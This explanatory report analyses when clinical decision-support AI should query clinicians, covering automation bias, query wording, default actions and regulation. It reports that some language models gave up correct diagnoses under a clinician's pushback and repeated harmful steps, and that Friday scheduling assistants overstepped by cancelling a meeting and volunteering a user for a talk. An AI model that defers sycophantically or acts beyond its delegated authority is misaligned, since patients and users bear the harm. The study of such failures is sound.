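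Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* describes a randomised crossover trial in which only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's output, mainly because the AI was wrong in just 120. Pathologists adopted the AI's error to the patient's detriment in 12 of those 120. At that one-in-ten rate, the sedation query would still be worth 2.7 points.

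Doctors can also agree with a machine without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' diagnoses matched it if it was on screen, and 38.8% matched it if the assistant ran unseen in the background. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish how large the automation bias is. The matches with the unseen assistant show that doctors and software can make the same mistake independently, so a doctor's agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

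Nearly all of this research concerns diagnosis, where the clinician has to work out the answer. A surgeon who arranged the noon operation already knows the answer, and an on-screen suggestion is unlikely to change it. The danger is that someone who doesn't know the plan might take the suggestion as a sign that somebody has checked.

### Hurried approval

Clinicians can also approve a suggestion without really considering it. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) found, in interviews and practical tests with 12 clinicians, that participants scanned a language model's output, picked out one cue that confirmed their view, and moved on. They engaged more critically when the format changed, for example to a diagram of the reasoning.

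Time pressure may make the mistakes clinicians make by following wrong AI advice bigger without making them more common. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. These switches to a wrong judgement made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but under pressure the estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so pathologists must have accepted the AI's advice in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong.

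Workplace data support the same conclusion, though more weakly. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compares auditors' reviews of mental health clinic notes before and after their software began recommending scores. Time per note fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes, and some of the auditors' scoring shifted. Nobody established which scores were right, and other things may have changed over the same period.

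Being asked questions can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people planned everyday purchases and trips with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. These participants were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of replies that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% of these faulty replies when the error was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

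The participants were not clinicians and little depended on their choices, but the finding matters for a system at level A2, which prepares an order and waits for confirmation. If the system asks about the sedation plan and then drafts an order that reduces the dose too fast, the doctor who has just answered may assume the system understood the answer and confirm the order without checking the rate. A hospital therefore shouldn't count the query and the confirmation as two independent safeguards.

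A clinician's review is least reliable when information is missing, as in the sedation example. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is absent. A doctor checking the order to lower the dose sees a sensible order and no mention of an operation on the screen.

### When the clinician steers the software

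A clinician's mistake can in turn mislead the system. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a study from March 2026, measured this with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight language models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions:

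1. It saw only the description of the patient.
2. It also saw an expert's reasoning, with the correct diagnosis among the possibilities and appropriate next steps.
3. It also saw flawed reasoning. The researchers had removed the correct diagnosis and substituted next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, many of them harmful.

The instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician. The researchers repeated each run 20 times.

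Expert reasoning made every model version more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Flawed reasoning made it less likely, by 5.4 points on average, with a significant fall in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost none. Part of the gain from expert reasoning came from copying, since the list that the models saw included the correct diagnosis.

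The harmful next steps are closer to what a clinical agent might carry out. Clinicians rated how much damage each one could do. Of the steps that could cause or hasten death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, the model gave way 97% of the time. When GPT-4o was wrong, it accepted every correction. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 gave way to arguments for a wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted only just over a quarter of the corrections.

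Neither pattern suits the sedation example. GPT-4o in effect sets r at 1 for everyone, so a system built that way would lower the dose based on an answer from a doctor who had never heard of the operation. A system as resistant to correction as GPT-5 might discount the surgeon's answer. The weight in the calculation has to depend on who is answering and what that person can know.

When the researchers put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to flawed reasoning, and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. They also consistently repeated far fewer harmful steps, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones at least occasionally. A system could therefore ask clinicians how sure they are and pass that to the model with their answer. The researchers also tried running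 the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

The flawed reasoning was written to be wrong, so the study does not show how often real clinicians mislead a system. Lopez and colleagues provide a rough indication from a separate set of 92 answers from 28 clinicians on six cases. In 25 of the answers, the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. These were hard cases, and a busy doctor might know the sedation plan better or worse than these clinicians knew the diagnoses.

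### When two clinicians disagree

In the same study, a second clinician rated 114 of the harmful next steps on a five-point scale from no harm to death, and gave the same rating as the first clinician for 78.1% of them. Agreement between the two doctors in the Pennsylvania study of patients' goals was similar.

How often two clinicians agree can be used to estimate r when nobody knows the right answers. If they answer a yes/no question independently and each is right with probability r, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 78% would mean that each is right about 87% of the time, which would make the sedation query worth 1.8 points. This is only an illustration, because the harm ratings had five levels rather than two. The method also fails if the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, as when two night doctors both missed the telephone call and so agree on the wrong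 answer.

Asking two people can help. Suppose the system lowers the dose only if both reply that the patient can wake. If each is right 90% of the time, asking both is worth 3.25 points and asking one is worth 2.28. The second answer adds about 1 point, roughly the penalty for a query, so it is hardly worth requesting. If each is right only 75% of the time, either answer alone is worth nothing, but the two together are worth 1.4 points. That would justify two queries if the penalty were 0.25 points each, but not if it were 1 point each.

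When two clinicians' answers differ, holding the dose is the cautious choice. Lopez and colleagues similarly kept the more severe rating when their raters disagreed. Holding the dose works when one clinician is mistaken about the plan, but it doesn't settle a dispute over what the plan should be. In that case neither answer is wrong and r has no meaning, so the system should escalate the dispute.

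### How the wording leads the answerer

A system can put the sedation query in several ways.

| Form | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the plan for this patient's sedation this morning?" | Takes longer to answer, and the software may misread the reply |
| Choice of options | "Awakening trial, deep sedation, or not sure?" | The list and its order steer the answer, and the true one may be missing |
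| Yes/no confirmation | "Lower the dose for an awakening trial?" | The clinician agrees without checking |

Survey researchers have studied the same trade-off between fixed options and open questions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing (2025)* notes that the choice, order and presentation of fixed options can lead people away from the correct answer. Open questions avoid this but can take more effort, so some people answer carelessly or not at all.

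American hospitals have rules on leading questions to doctors, because a leading question about a diagnosis can raise the bill. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022), the federal agency that runs Medicare regards direct questions about a specific diagnosis as "overly leading". Staff who need a record clarified therefore usually offer several options. ACDIS and AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), from two professional associations for records staff, allow a yes/no question only about something the record already contains. The question's heading may mention "respiratory status" but not the suspected diagnosis. The question should report a heart rate of 120 without calling it abnormally fast, and should cite where the figure appears in the record. The guidelines also apply to software prompts, and they recognise "unable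 to determine" as a response.

These rules rest on professional consensus and concern billing records, but they also apply well to queries from decision-support systems. A sedation query could read "Oxygen level steady since midnight; no operation entered in the record" instead of "Patient ready to wake", so that the doctor can see what the system has not found. The options should include deep sedation for some other reason, in case the system's list of goals is incomplete, and "I don't know", which made the covering doctor's answer above usable.

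In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how the wording of a model's advice affects clinicians' decisions. They showed 438 clinicians eight invented calls to a crisis hotline and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Some clinicians saw advice from a model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Clinicians who saw no advice showed no bias against either group. When the model made a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), the odds that a clinician called the police were 2.8 times as high as without it. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the flag had no measurable effect, and clinicians' decisions stayed unbiased.

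Flags from an unbiased model still raised the odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.6, so clinicians did not ignore them. The groups were small, at 79 to 102 clinicians each, and the task was to judge risk, not to report a fact about a colleague's plan. Still, the result favours a query that reports what the system has observed and leaves out the action it would take.

The system could also withhold its own view until the clinician has replied. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework for diagnostic tools, which warns that showing AI information immediately can bias a doctor's interpretation, while a delay may encourage fuller engagement. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, however, the physicians answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers afterwards. A sedation system has less need to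 show its view at any stage, because it asks in order to learn the plan, not to dispute it. If a hospital does want doctors to see the view, showing how reliable it is may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half the AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. Accuracy ratings and a traffic light beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

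If a yes/no question is unavoidable, an unthinking "yes" should lead to the safer action. Suppose clinicians say "yes" without checking on 20% of mornings and are otherwise right. Asking "Lower the dose?" is then worth 1.2 points. Asking "Should this patient stay deeply sedated this morning?" is worth 3.4, because a careless "yes" only means that the patient misses a trial of a lower dose. The second wording is still leading, so a unit that uses it should watch for patients who stay asleep for days because of careless answers.

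### When an imperfect answer beats none

Clinicians who make mistakes can still improve greatly on software alone. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced the share of computer-transcribed notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the exchange between physician and machine corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes up consultations, counters that a clinician can be formally responsible for checking without checking effectively. Both can be true, because the value of a check depends on how many errors there are and whether the reviewer can see them.

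In the calculation for the sedation query, if asking carried no penalty, it would be better than not asking whenever the clinician was right more than 78% of the time. A penalty of 1 point raises that threshold to 83%. If, in addition, only 53% of answers arrive in time, the threshold is 88%.

Whether a reply can change the action also depends on the probability the system assigned to "awake" before asking. With a clinician who is right 90% of the time, that probability must be between about 0.48 and 0.99. Below that range, even a clear "the patient can wake" would not bring it up to the system's threshold. The system would then hold the dose despite the clinician's answer, and it must tell the clinician so, or the clinician will believe that the patient is waking up.

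Apart from the burden of asking, an imperfect answer does harm only when the system overestimates the answer's reliability, r. A system that assumes r is 90% when it is 70% expects to gain 2.28 points from each query but actually loses 1.56.

A hospital can check the figure by comparing the answers with what happened later in the day, and should count the two kinds of mistake separately. Among 100 queries, about 30 would fall on mornings when the team wanted deep sedation. If clinicians wrongly cleared the patient on three of those, the true rate of that mistake could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The query loses its value at 28%, even if every other answer is right, so 100 queries would be barely enough to justify letting the system act on the replies.

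## What should a system do while it waits for an answer?

A correct answer is less useful if it arrives late, and an infusion pump, for example, has to run at some dose while the system waits. The system's default action affects every patient it asks about, including those for whom nobody replies.

### How much value a delay removes

So far we have treated an answer to the sedation query as worthless after the eight o'clock trial, but on many units the trial could start later. If the system asks at seven, an answer by eight keeps its full value of 4.2 points. An answer between eight and ten is worth half, because the patient still gets a trial but has less of the day left to come off the ventilator. After ten, the answer is worth nothing because the staff have moved on to other work.

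Clinicians evaluated 53% of the TREWS sepsis alerts within an hour and another 20% within three hours. If they answered the sedation query at the same pace, and always correctly, it would be worth

0.53 × 4.2 + 0.20 × 2.1 = 2.65 points

That is 1.55 points less than an immediate answer. Late answers account for 0.42 of the loss, and the other 1.13 comes from the 27% of mornings when nobody replies by ten. Reaching somebody therefore matters more than hurrying the people who would reply anyway.

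The table adds the two ends of the range for most other alert systems and counts all those responses as arriving within the hour, which is generous. It then subtracts either 0.25 points for the doctor's time alone or the full point appropriate for a doctor who already has a query or two.

| Answers | Value | After the doctor's time | After a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% within an hour, 20% more within three | 2.65 | 2.40 | 1.65 |
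| 45% within an hour, none later | 1.89 | 1.64 | 0.89 |
| 6% within an hour, none later | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

The last row slightly overstates the time doctors lose to queries, since a doctor who never opens a query loses none. But a hospital that gets answers to only 6% of its queries gains almost nothing by sending them.

### What the system can do in the meantime

In the sedation example, the system can hold the dose until a clinician tells it otherwise. The expected score is 5.8 for holding plus 2.65 for the chance of a useful answer, or 8.45 before subtracting the penalty for asking. Holding is also what the system would do if it could not ask at all. This is a good test of a default, because on about one morning in four nobody replies in time and the system keeps holding.

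The system could also take a small step that it can undo, such as lowering the dose slightly so that the patient sleeps more lightly and wakes sooner once a doctor agrees to the trial. Suppose this head start restores the full value of answers that arrive between eight and ten, which adds 0.42 points. On the three mornings in ten when the team wants deep sedation, the lighter sleep does some harm, h. The step is worth taking only if 0.3h is less than 0.42, so h must be below 1.4 points. Waking the patient completely on such a morning does 50 points of harm, so the small step would have to be at least 35 times less harmful. Lighter sleep may do more harm than that to a patient whose lungs need gentle ventilation.

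While it waits, it is safer for the system to take steps that don't change the patient's treatment, such as running the safety screen or warning the respiratory therapist that a trial may start at short notice. A wrong guess then wastes a few minutes of staff time. Horvitz recommends this approach for software in general, which should favor "doing less" but doing it correctly when it is uncertain what to do. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to choose the day.

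If nobody replies, the system can ask someone else. Of the TREWS alerts still open after an hour, clinicians evaluated 43% in the next two hours. That is about 24% an hour, less than half the rate in the first hour, so a doctor who has not replied by eight is probably busy or off duty. After eight, waiting for that doctor alone is worth about 0.9 points (0.43 × 2.1). If the system also asks the surgeon, and the surgeon replies at the TREWS pace and independently of the first doctor, the chance that at least one of them answers by ten is at least 73%. This raises the value of waiting to about 1.5 points, and the gain of 0.6 exceeds the 0.25 points assigned to the surgeon's time. The second attempt should go to a pager, because pages worked far better than an icon in the study by Harrison and colleagues.

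The boldest choice is to act and notify. The system lowers the dose, tells the doctor, and turns the pump back up if the doctor objects. On a morning when the team wants deep sedation, a timely objection limits the damage to a score of 5, the same as when a nurse sees the patient begin to stir. Without an objection, the score is −40. If r is the chance of a timely objection, the expected score is

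0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × [5r − 40(1 − r)] = 13.5r − 5

At the TREWS rate of 53%, holding the dose and asking comes to 2.2, far below the 5.8 for holding it and telling nobody. Acting and notifying is better than holding silently only if doctors catch more than 80% of the mistakes, and better than holding and asking only if they catch nearly all of them. Acting and notifying suits software whose mistakes are easy to correct, such as the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, which asked fewer questions when users could correct it later.

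### When holding is the dangerous choice

Holding is a safe default for the sedated patient because an extra morning asleep does limited harm. Another patient is on a drug that keeps blood pressure up, and at three in the morning the pressure starts to fall. The system can raise the dose. The team probably wants full treatment, but the family met the doctors the previous evening and may have agreed to move to comfort care. Nobody has written a note. The scores are again invented.

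| Action | Team wants full treatment (0.7) | Team has moved to comfort care (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Hold the dose for an hour | −40 | 10 | −25.0 |

Even if the penalty for treating someone who has chosen comfort care were 40 instead of 4, raising the dose would score −5, which is still much better than −25. Staff can also stop the drug as soon as a doctor replies, whereas an hour of very low blood pressure can permanently damage the brain and kidneys.

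The beliefs are the same as in the sedation example, but the threshold for acting has moved from 0.89 to 0.11. Horvitz describes a milder form of this shift in office software. The threshold falls as a user becomes more rushed, because failing to help does more harm, and rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action is more annoying.

The next table uses the TREWS rate for both patients and counts only replies within the hour. The scores leave out the downsides of asking.

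| While the system waits | Sedation | Falling blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until a clinician replies | 8.0 | −6.5 at best |
| Act, notify, and reverse if a clinician objects | 2.2 | 9.2 |

The −6.5 score assumes that a reply within the hour undoes all the harm of waiting, so the true score would be worse. A hospital-wide rule such as "if in doubt, do nothing" would therefore protect the first patient but injure the second. Designers have to choose a default for each query before the system sends it, and that choice depends more on the harm of waiting than on uncertainty about the goal.

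### How long to wait before taking the decision back

When LookOut asked a user whether to schedule a meeting and got no reply, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut waited longer if the user probably wanted the service, or if the microphone picked up a "hmm". Doing nothing was a reasonable response to silence because the user could still open the calendar with one click.

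Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied a harder case in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), in which other people were waiting too. Each member of their research group had a software assistant, called Friday, that could tell colleagues its user would be late, move a meeting or put the user forward to give a talk. The first version learned from examples when to leave a decision to the user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

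The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted on its own judgement. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third applied a rule it had learned and postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Their solution was to plan a sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. "H(5)A", for example, means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent decides. The expected utility of asking, waiting until time T and then deciding is

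EU = Σ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] + [1 − P(T)] × [Q_A − W(T)]

The sum runs over each moment t up to T, and p(t) is the chance that the person answers at that moment. P(T) is the chance of an answer by T. Q_H is the expected quality of the person's decision, Q_A is the expected quality of the agent's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. For the sedation query with a limit of one hour, Q_H is 10, Q_A is 5.8 and waiting causes no loss, so the result is 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 5.8 = 8.0, as in the table.

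The formula implies that the system should take a decision back from the person once the harm from the remaining wait would outweigh the benefit of their better judgement. For the patient with falling blood pressure, a doctor's answer would add 1.8 points to the 8.2 for raising the dose at once. If the harm from waiting builds up evenly over the hour, each minute loses about 0.6 points, so a three-minute wait would cancel the doctor's entire contribution. The system should therefore raise the dose first and ask afterwards.

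If each minute of waiting adds the same harm and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, a system that was right to wait at first is right to keep waiting indefinitely, because its prospects are the same at every moment. In the TREWS figures, the chance of a reply fell sharply after the first hour, which is a reason not to design a hospital system to wait indefinitely.

A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for a reply, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues show that these steps help most when the chance of a reply is moderate. Extra time helps little if the person is unlikely to answer, and it is unnecessary if they are about to. For the sedation query, the unit could put the patient last on the morning's list of trials. If answers before ten then keep their full value, the change is worth 0.42 points, so it is a good idea if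 it inconveniences the therapist by less than that. People tolerate each delay less well than the one before, and the final version of Friday could not postpone the same meeting more than three times.

No single time limit worked for every decision. Users typically replied in about five minutes at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, and took about two days to say whether they wanted to give a talk. The researchers estimated that H(5)A does well when the assistant's judgement is about as good as the user's and very badly when the user's is ten times better. A limit that a hospital tuned on weekday mornings would probably be wrong overnight. The model also assumes that any answer is correct, so it overvalues waiting for a person who may not know the plan.

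### Several questions for one doctor

On one unit, the same doctor may get questions from separate software for sedation, antibiotics and fluids. Wang, Liu and Wang model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026). Several AI agents share one human, and each has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period an agent can search existing records, do work that does not depend on the missing information, or send the human a question. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each unfinished task adds a penalty every period, which is larger for urgent tasks. Searching, notifying the human and the time the human takes to answer add further penalties.

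Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the record holds the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search a certain number of times and then ask. In the paper's example, where each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for notifying the human is 1.5 or less, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

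An agent may keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. This can make more work for the human, because an agent that can still search loses less by asking early. In one example, the option lowers the total loss only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, and raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. A hospital that allows withdrawal should expect more queries, and a doctor who has already read a query doesn't recover that time when the system withdraws it.

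The obvious way to share a doctor's attention is to give each question a priority score based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right. Their example has three tasks:

- A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records.
- B is a quarter as urgent, with a 10% chance.
- C is half as urgent as B, and only the human can answer it.

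The table gives the expected total cost according to which question the human answers first.

| Questions waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is also waiting, the human should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. While the human deals with B, agent A searches the records and will probably find its own answer, which leaves the human free for C. If the human starts with A, B and C will probably both have to wait. Any score based on each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

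Comparing every possible plan takes too much computation as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the human. They then calculate the extra loss from sharing. For example, if the human is available half the time and two tasks of urgency 4 and 1 both need an answer, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. The method adds up these extra losses to estimate the future loss of each plan, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

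Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Little of this saving came from coordination, since agents that each calculated sensibly but ignored the others had costs only about 1% higher. Coordination mattered more with 48 tasks, where it saved 12%, and in a few of the small sets, where it saved up to 17%. A unit with three or four queries a morning should first make sure that each system weighs its own questions properly.

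The model leaves out several features of a hospital:

- Every answer is correct, and so is everything an agent finds in the records.
- An agent never acts on a guess, so there is no default action.
- The human's availability in one period says nothing about the next, whereas a doctor on a round is available for an hour and then absent for three.
- The agents know the chances of finding an answer and of reaching the human. When the researchers understated the human's availability, the coordinated method did slightly worse than agents that ignored one another.
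- The human answers at the same rate however many questions are waiting. Clinicians who receive more alerts seem to answer fewer of them, so coordination may be worth more in a hospital than in the model.

### How early in a task a question helps

The sedation query concerns one decision, so it has to come before the pump changes. A system that plans a patient's sedation over several days takes many steps that depend on the goal, so if it asks late, much of its work may already be wrong. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly the value of an answer falls. The study removed one piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 AI agent tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. The agents could not ask for it. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

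| When the missing information arrived | Goal, short tasks with software tools | Data source, short tasks with software tools | Goal, repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool tasks, telling the agent its goal after the first tenth of the work recovered nearly all the lost success, but telling it after 70% of the work did not help. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by commitment, the share of the steps taken so far that depended on the missing information. Every step depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular data source. An answer's value is at most its initial value multiplied by one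 minus the commitment.

The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the results only partly support this. In the tool tasks, a late answer about data left the agents below the baseline, but agents repairing code still gained from learning the goal 90% of the way through. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of answers about the goal made no clear difference. The groups were also small, with the steepest column based on 18 combinations of task and model.

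The agents did not choose good moments to ask on their own. In 300 separate sessions of the office tasks where they could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A hospital should therefore not leave the timing of questions about goals to the language model, and can instead require the system to ask before the first step that depends on the goal.

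### What a hospital can arrange in advance

The simplest arrangement is for the software to check the chart before it sends anything. *Cancer Care Team's Management of Clinical Alerts* describes alerts that a cancer service received when patients reported troubling symptoms. Of the 496 actions that staff recorded, 83 (17%) ended when someone read the notes and decided there was no need to contact the patient, for example because the team was already managing the problem. Software might have resolved some of those cases without alerting staff. The true share is uncertain because staff recorded an action for fewer than half of the alerts. The hospital clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed also complained that they often received alerts despite information that should have suppressed them.

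Before sending the sedation query, the system should check the operating theatre's booking list as well as the chart, and it should keep checking the list while it waits for an answer. If someone books the noon operation at 7:20, the system can withdraw the query and hold the dose.

A system should hold questions that can wait and send them together. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends grouping non-urgent messages and paging the doctor only when a set number have accumulated, and it cites a study in which 68% of pages were not urgent. If each answer takes half a minute and getting back to work takes two minutes, five separate queries take a doctor 12.5 minutes and one batch of five takes 4.5.

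According to the same article, clinicians often cannot tell an urgent page from the rest, so they have to treat every page as urgent. Software can work out when each answer will stop being useful and label the query with that deadline. In *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer*, a European trial, staff had 30 minutes to view a red alert and eight hours to view an amber one. They met the deadline for 85% of red alerts and 95% of amber ones. These figures cover viewing an alert, not answering it, and come from staff taking part in a trial, but they suggest that clinicians can work to two different deadlines.

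A ward round is a natural time to ask a batch of questions, although the system would have to ask the sedation query at the previous day's round. At four in the afternoon, the doctor would truthfully say that the patient could wake the next morning, but the evening telephone call would make that answer wrong. Questions about the next day should wait until the evening handover, and the system should ask the doctor to report any change.

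A standing instruction can make a question unnecessary. Users of the Friday assistants could write rules limiting what the software did, and it then looked for the best plan that obeyed them. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is the opt-out rule for the daily trials described earlier.

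Suppose the unit tells its doctors that the system will lower the dose for every patient who passes the screen, unless someone has entered a plan for deep sedation. This rule gives doctors a reason to record their plans. If they enter 90% of the plans that now go unrecorded, the probability of "awake" when there is no entry rises from 0.70 to 0.96, and the system can lower the dose without asking. The average score is then 8.5, the same as for holding and asking, and no doctor receives a query. The rule is better than holding the dose as long as doctors enter at least 72% of those plans. Below that share the rule is dangerous, so the unit should measure the share before it lets the software control the pump.

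When a question is still necessary, the system might first ask whoever is easiest to reach. Suppose the bedside nurse replies at once, knows the plan on half the mornings and otherwise answers "I don't know". Asking the nurse is worth 2.1 points. Asking the doctor only when the nurse doesn't know adds half of 2.65, for a total of 3.4, and halves the number of queries the doctor receives. This depends on nurses feeling free to say that they don't know. For a question about a drug, such as whether a paralysing agent is still working, the system could ask the pharmacist instead of the nurse.

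The person who receives a prompt may lack the authority to answer it. *Impact of an electronic antibiotic time-out best practice alert on antibiotic use* reports on prompts at seven US hospitals that asked prescribers to reconsider a patient's antibiotics. The most common first reply, at 29%, was "remind me in 10 minutes". Senior doctors chose it 14.5% of the time, doctors in training 45.5%, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants 50%. Senior doctors were also several times more likely to choose to change the antibiotic. The others may have been busier, but many of them probably could not make the decision alone. If so, a system that receives this reply should ask who can decide instead of prompting the same person again ten minutes later.

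## When must a clinician decide, whatever the question is worth?

The calculation so far assumes that the system may take whichever action scores highest, but laws, licensing rules and professional standards often forbid this. They can require a clinician's decision even when the system is nearly sure of the goal and an answer would be worth almost nothing. They can also let a device act hundreds of times a day without asking anyone, as long as it stays within fixed limits.

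In the United States, several bodies set these rules. The FDA decides which software it will oversee as a medical device, the states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs, and professional organisations give non-binding advice. A sedation system could meet one body's rules and still break another's.

### What the FDA decides

The current FDA guidance on decision-support software dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It explains a law under which some of this software is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

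1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

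A program that suggests a lower sedative dose based on the nurses' scores, and shows those scores, might meet all four criteria. A program that reads a continuous signal from the bedside monitor would fail the first, because the FDA counts repeated measurements over time as a pattern. A program that turns down the pump itself would almost certainly fail the third, because it makes no recommendation.

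Failing a criterion makes the software a device, but that alone does not require a clinician to approve each action. The FDA has long regulated devices that act alone. But *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency has not yet cleared any service in which AI prescribes drugs autonomously.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency intends not to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law and does not explain how a developer should judge what is appropriate. That omission matters in the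 sedation example, where an awakening trial looks like the one appropriate option from the record alone but is wrong because of the noon operation.

### State laws and Utah's pilots

States have been more active than the federal government. By mid-October 2026, 30 state legislatures had passed 115 measures on AI that year, according to a count cited in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). At least five states restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. A California law taking effect in January 2027 requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI.

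Utah has gone the other way. In one pilot, an AI agent from the company Doctronic processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions, and LaRocco and colleagues put the number of drugs it covers at 192. A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) describes it in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and the physicians' review loosens in stages:

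| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

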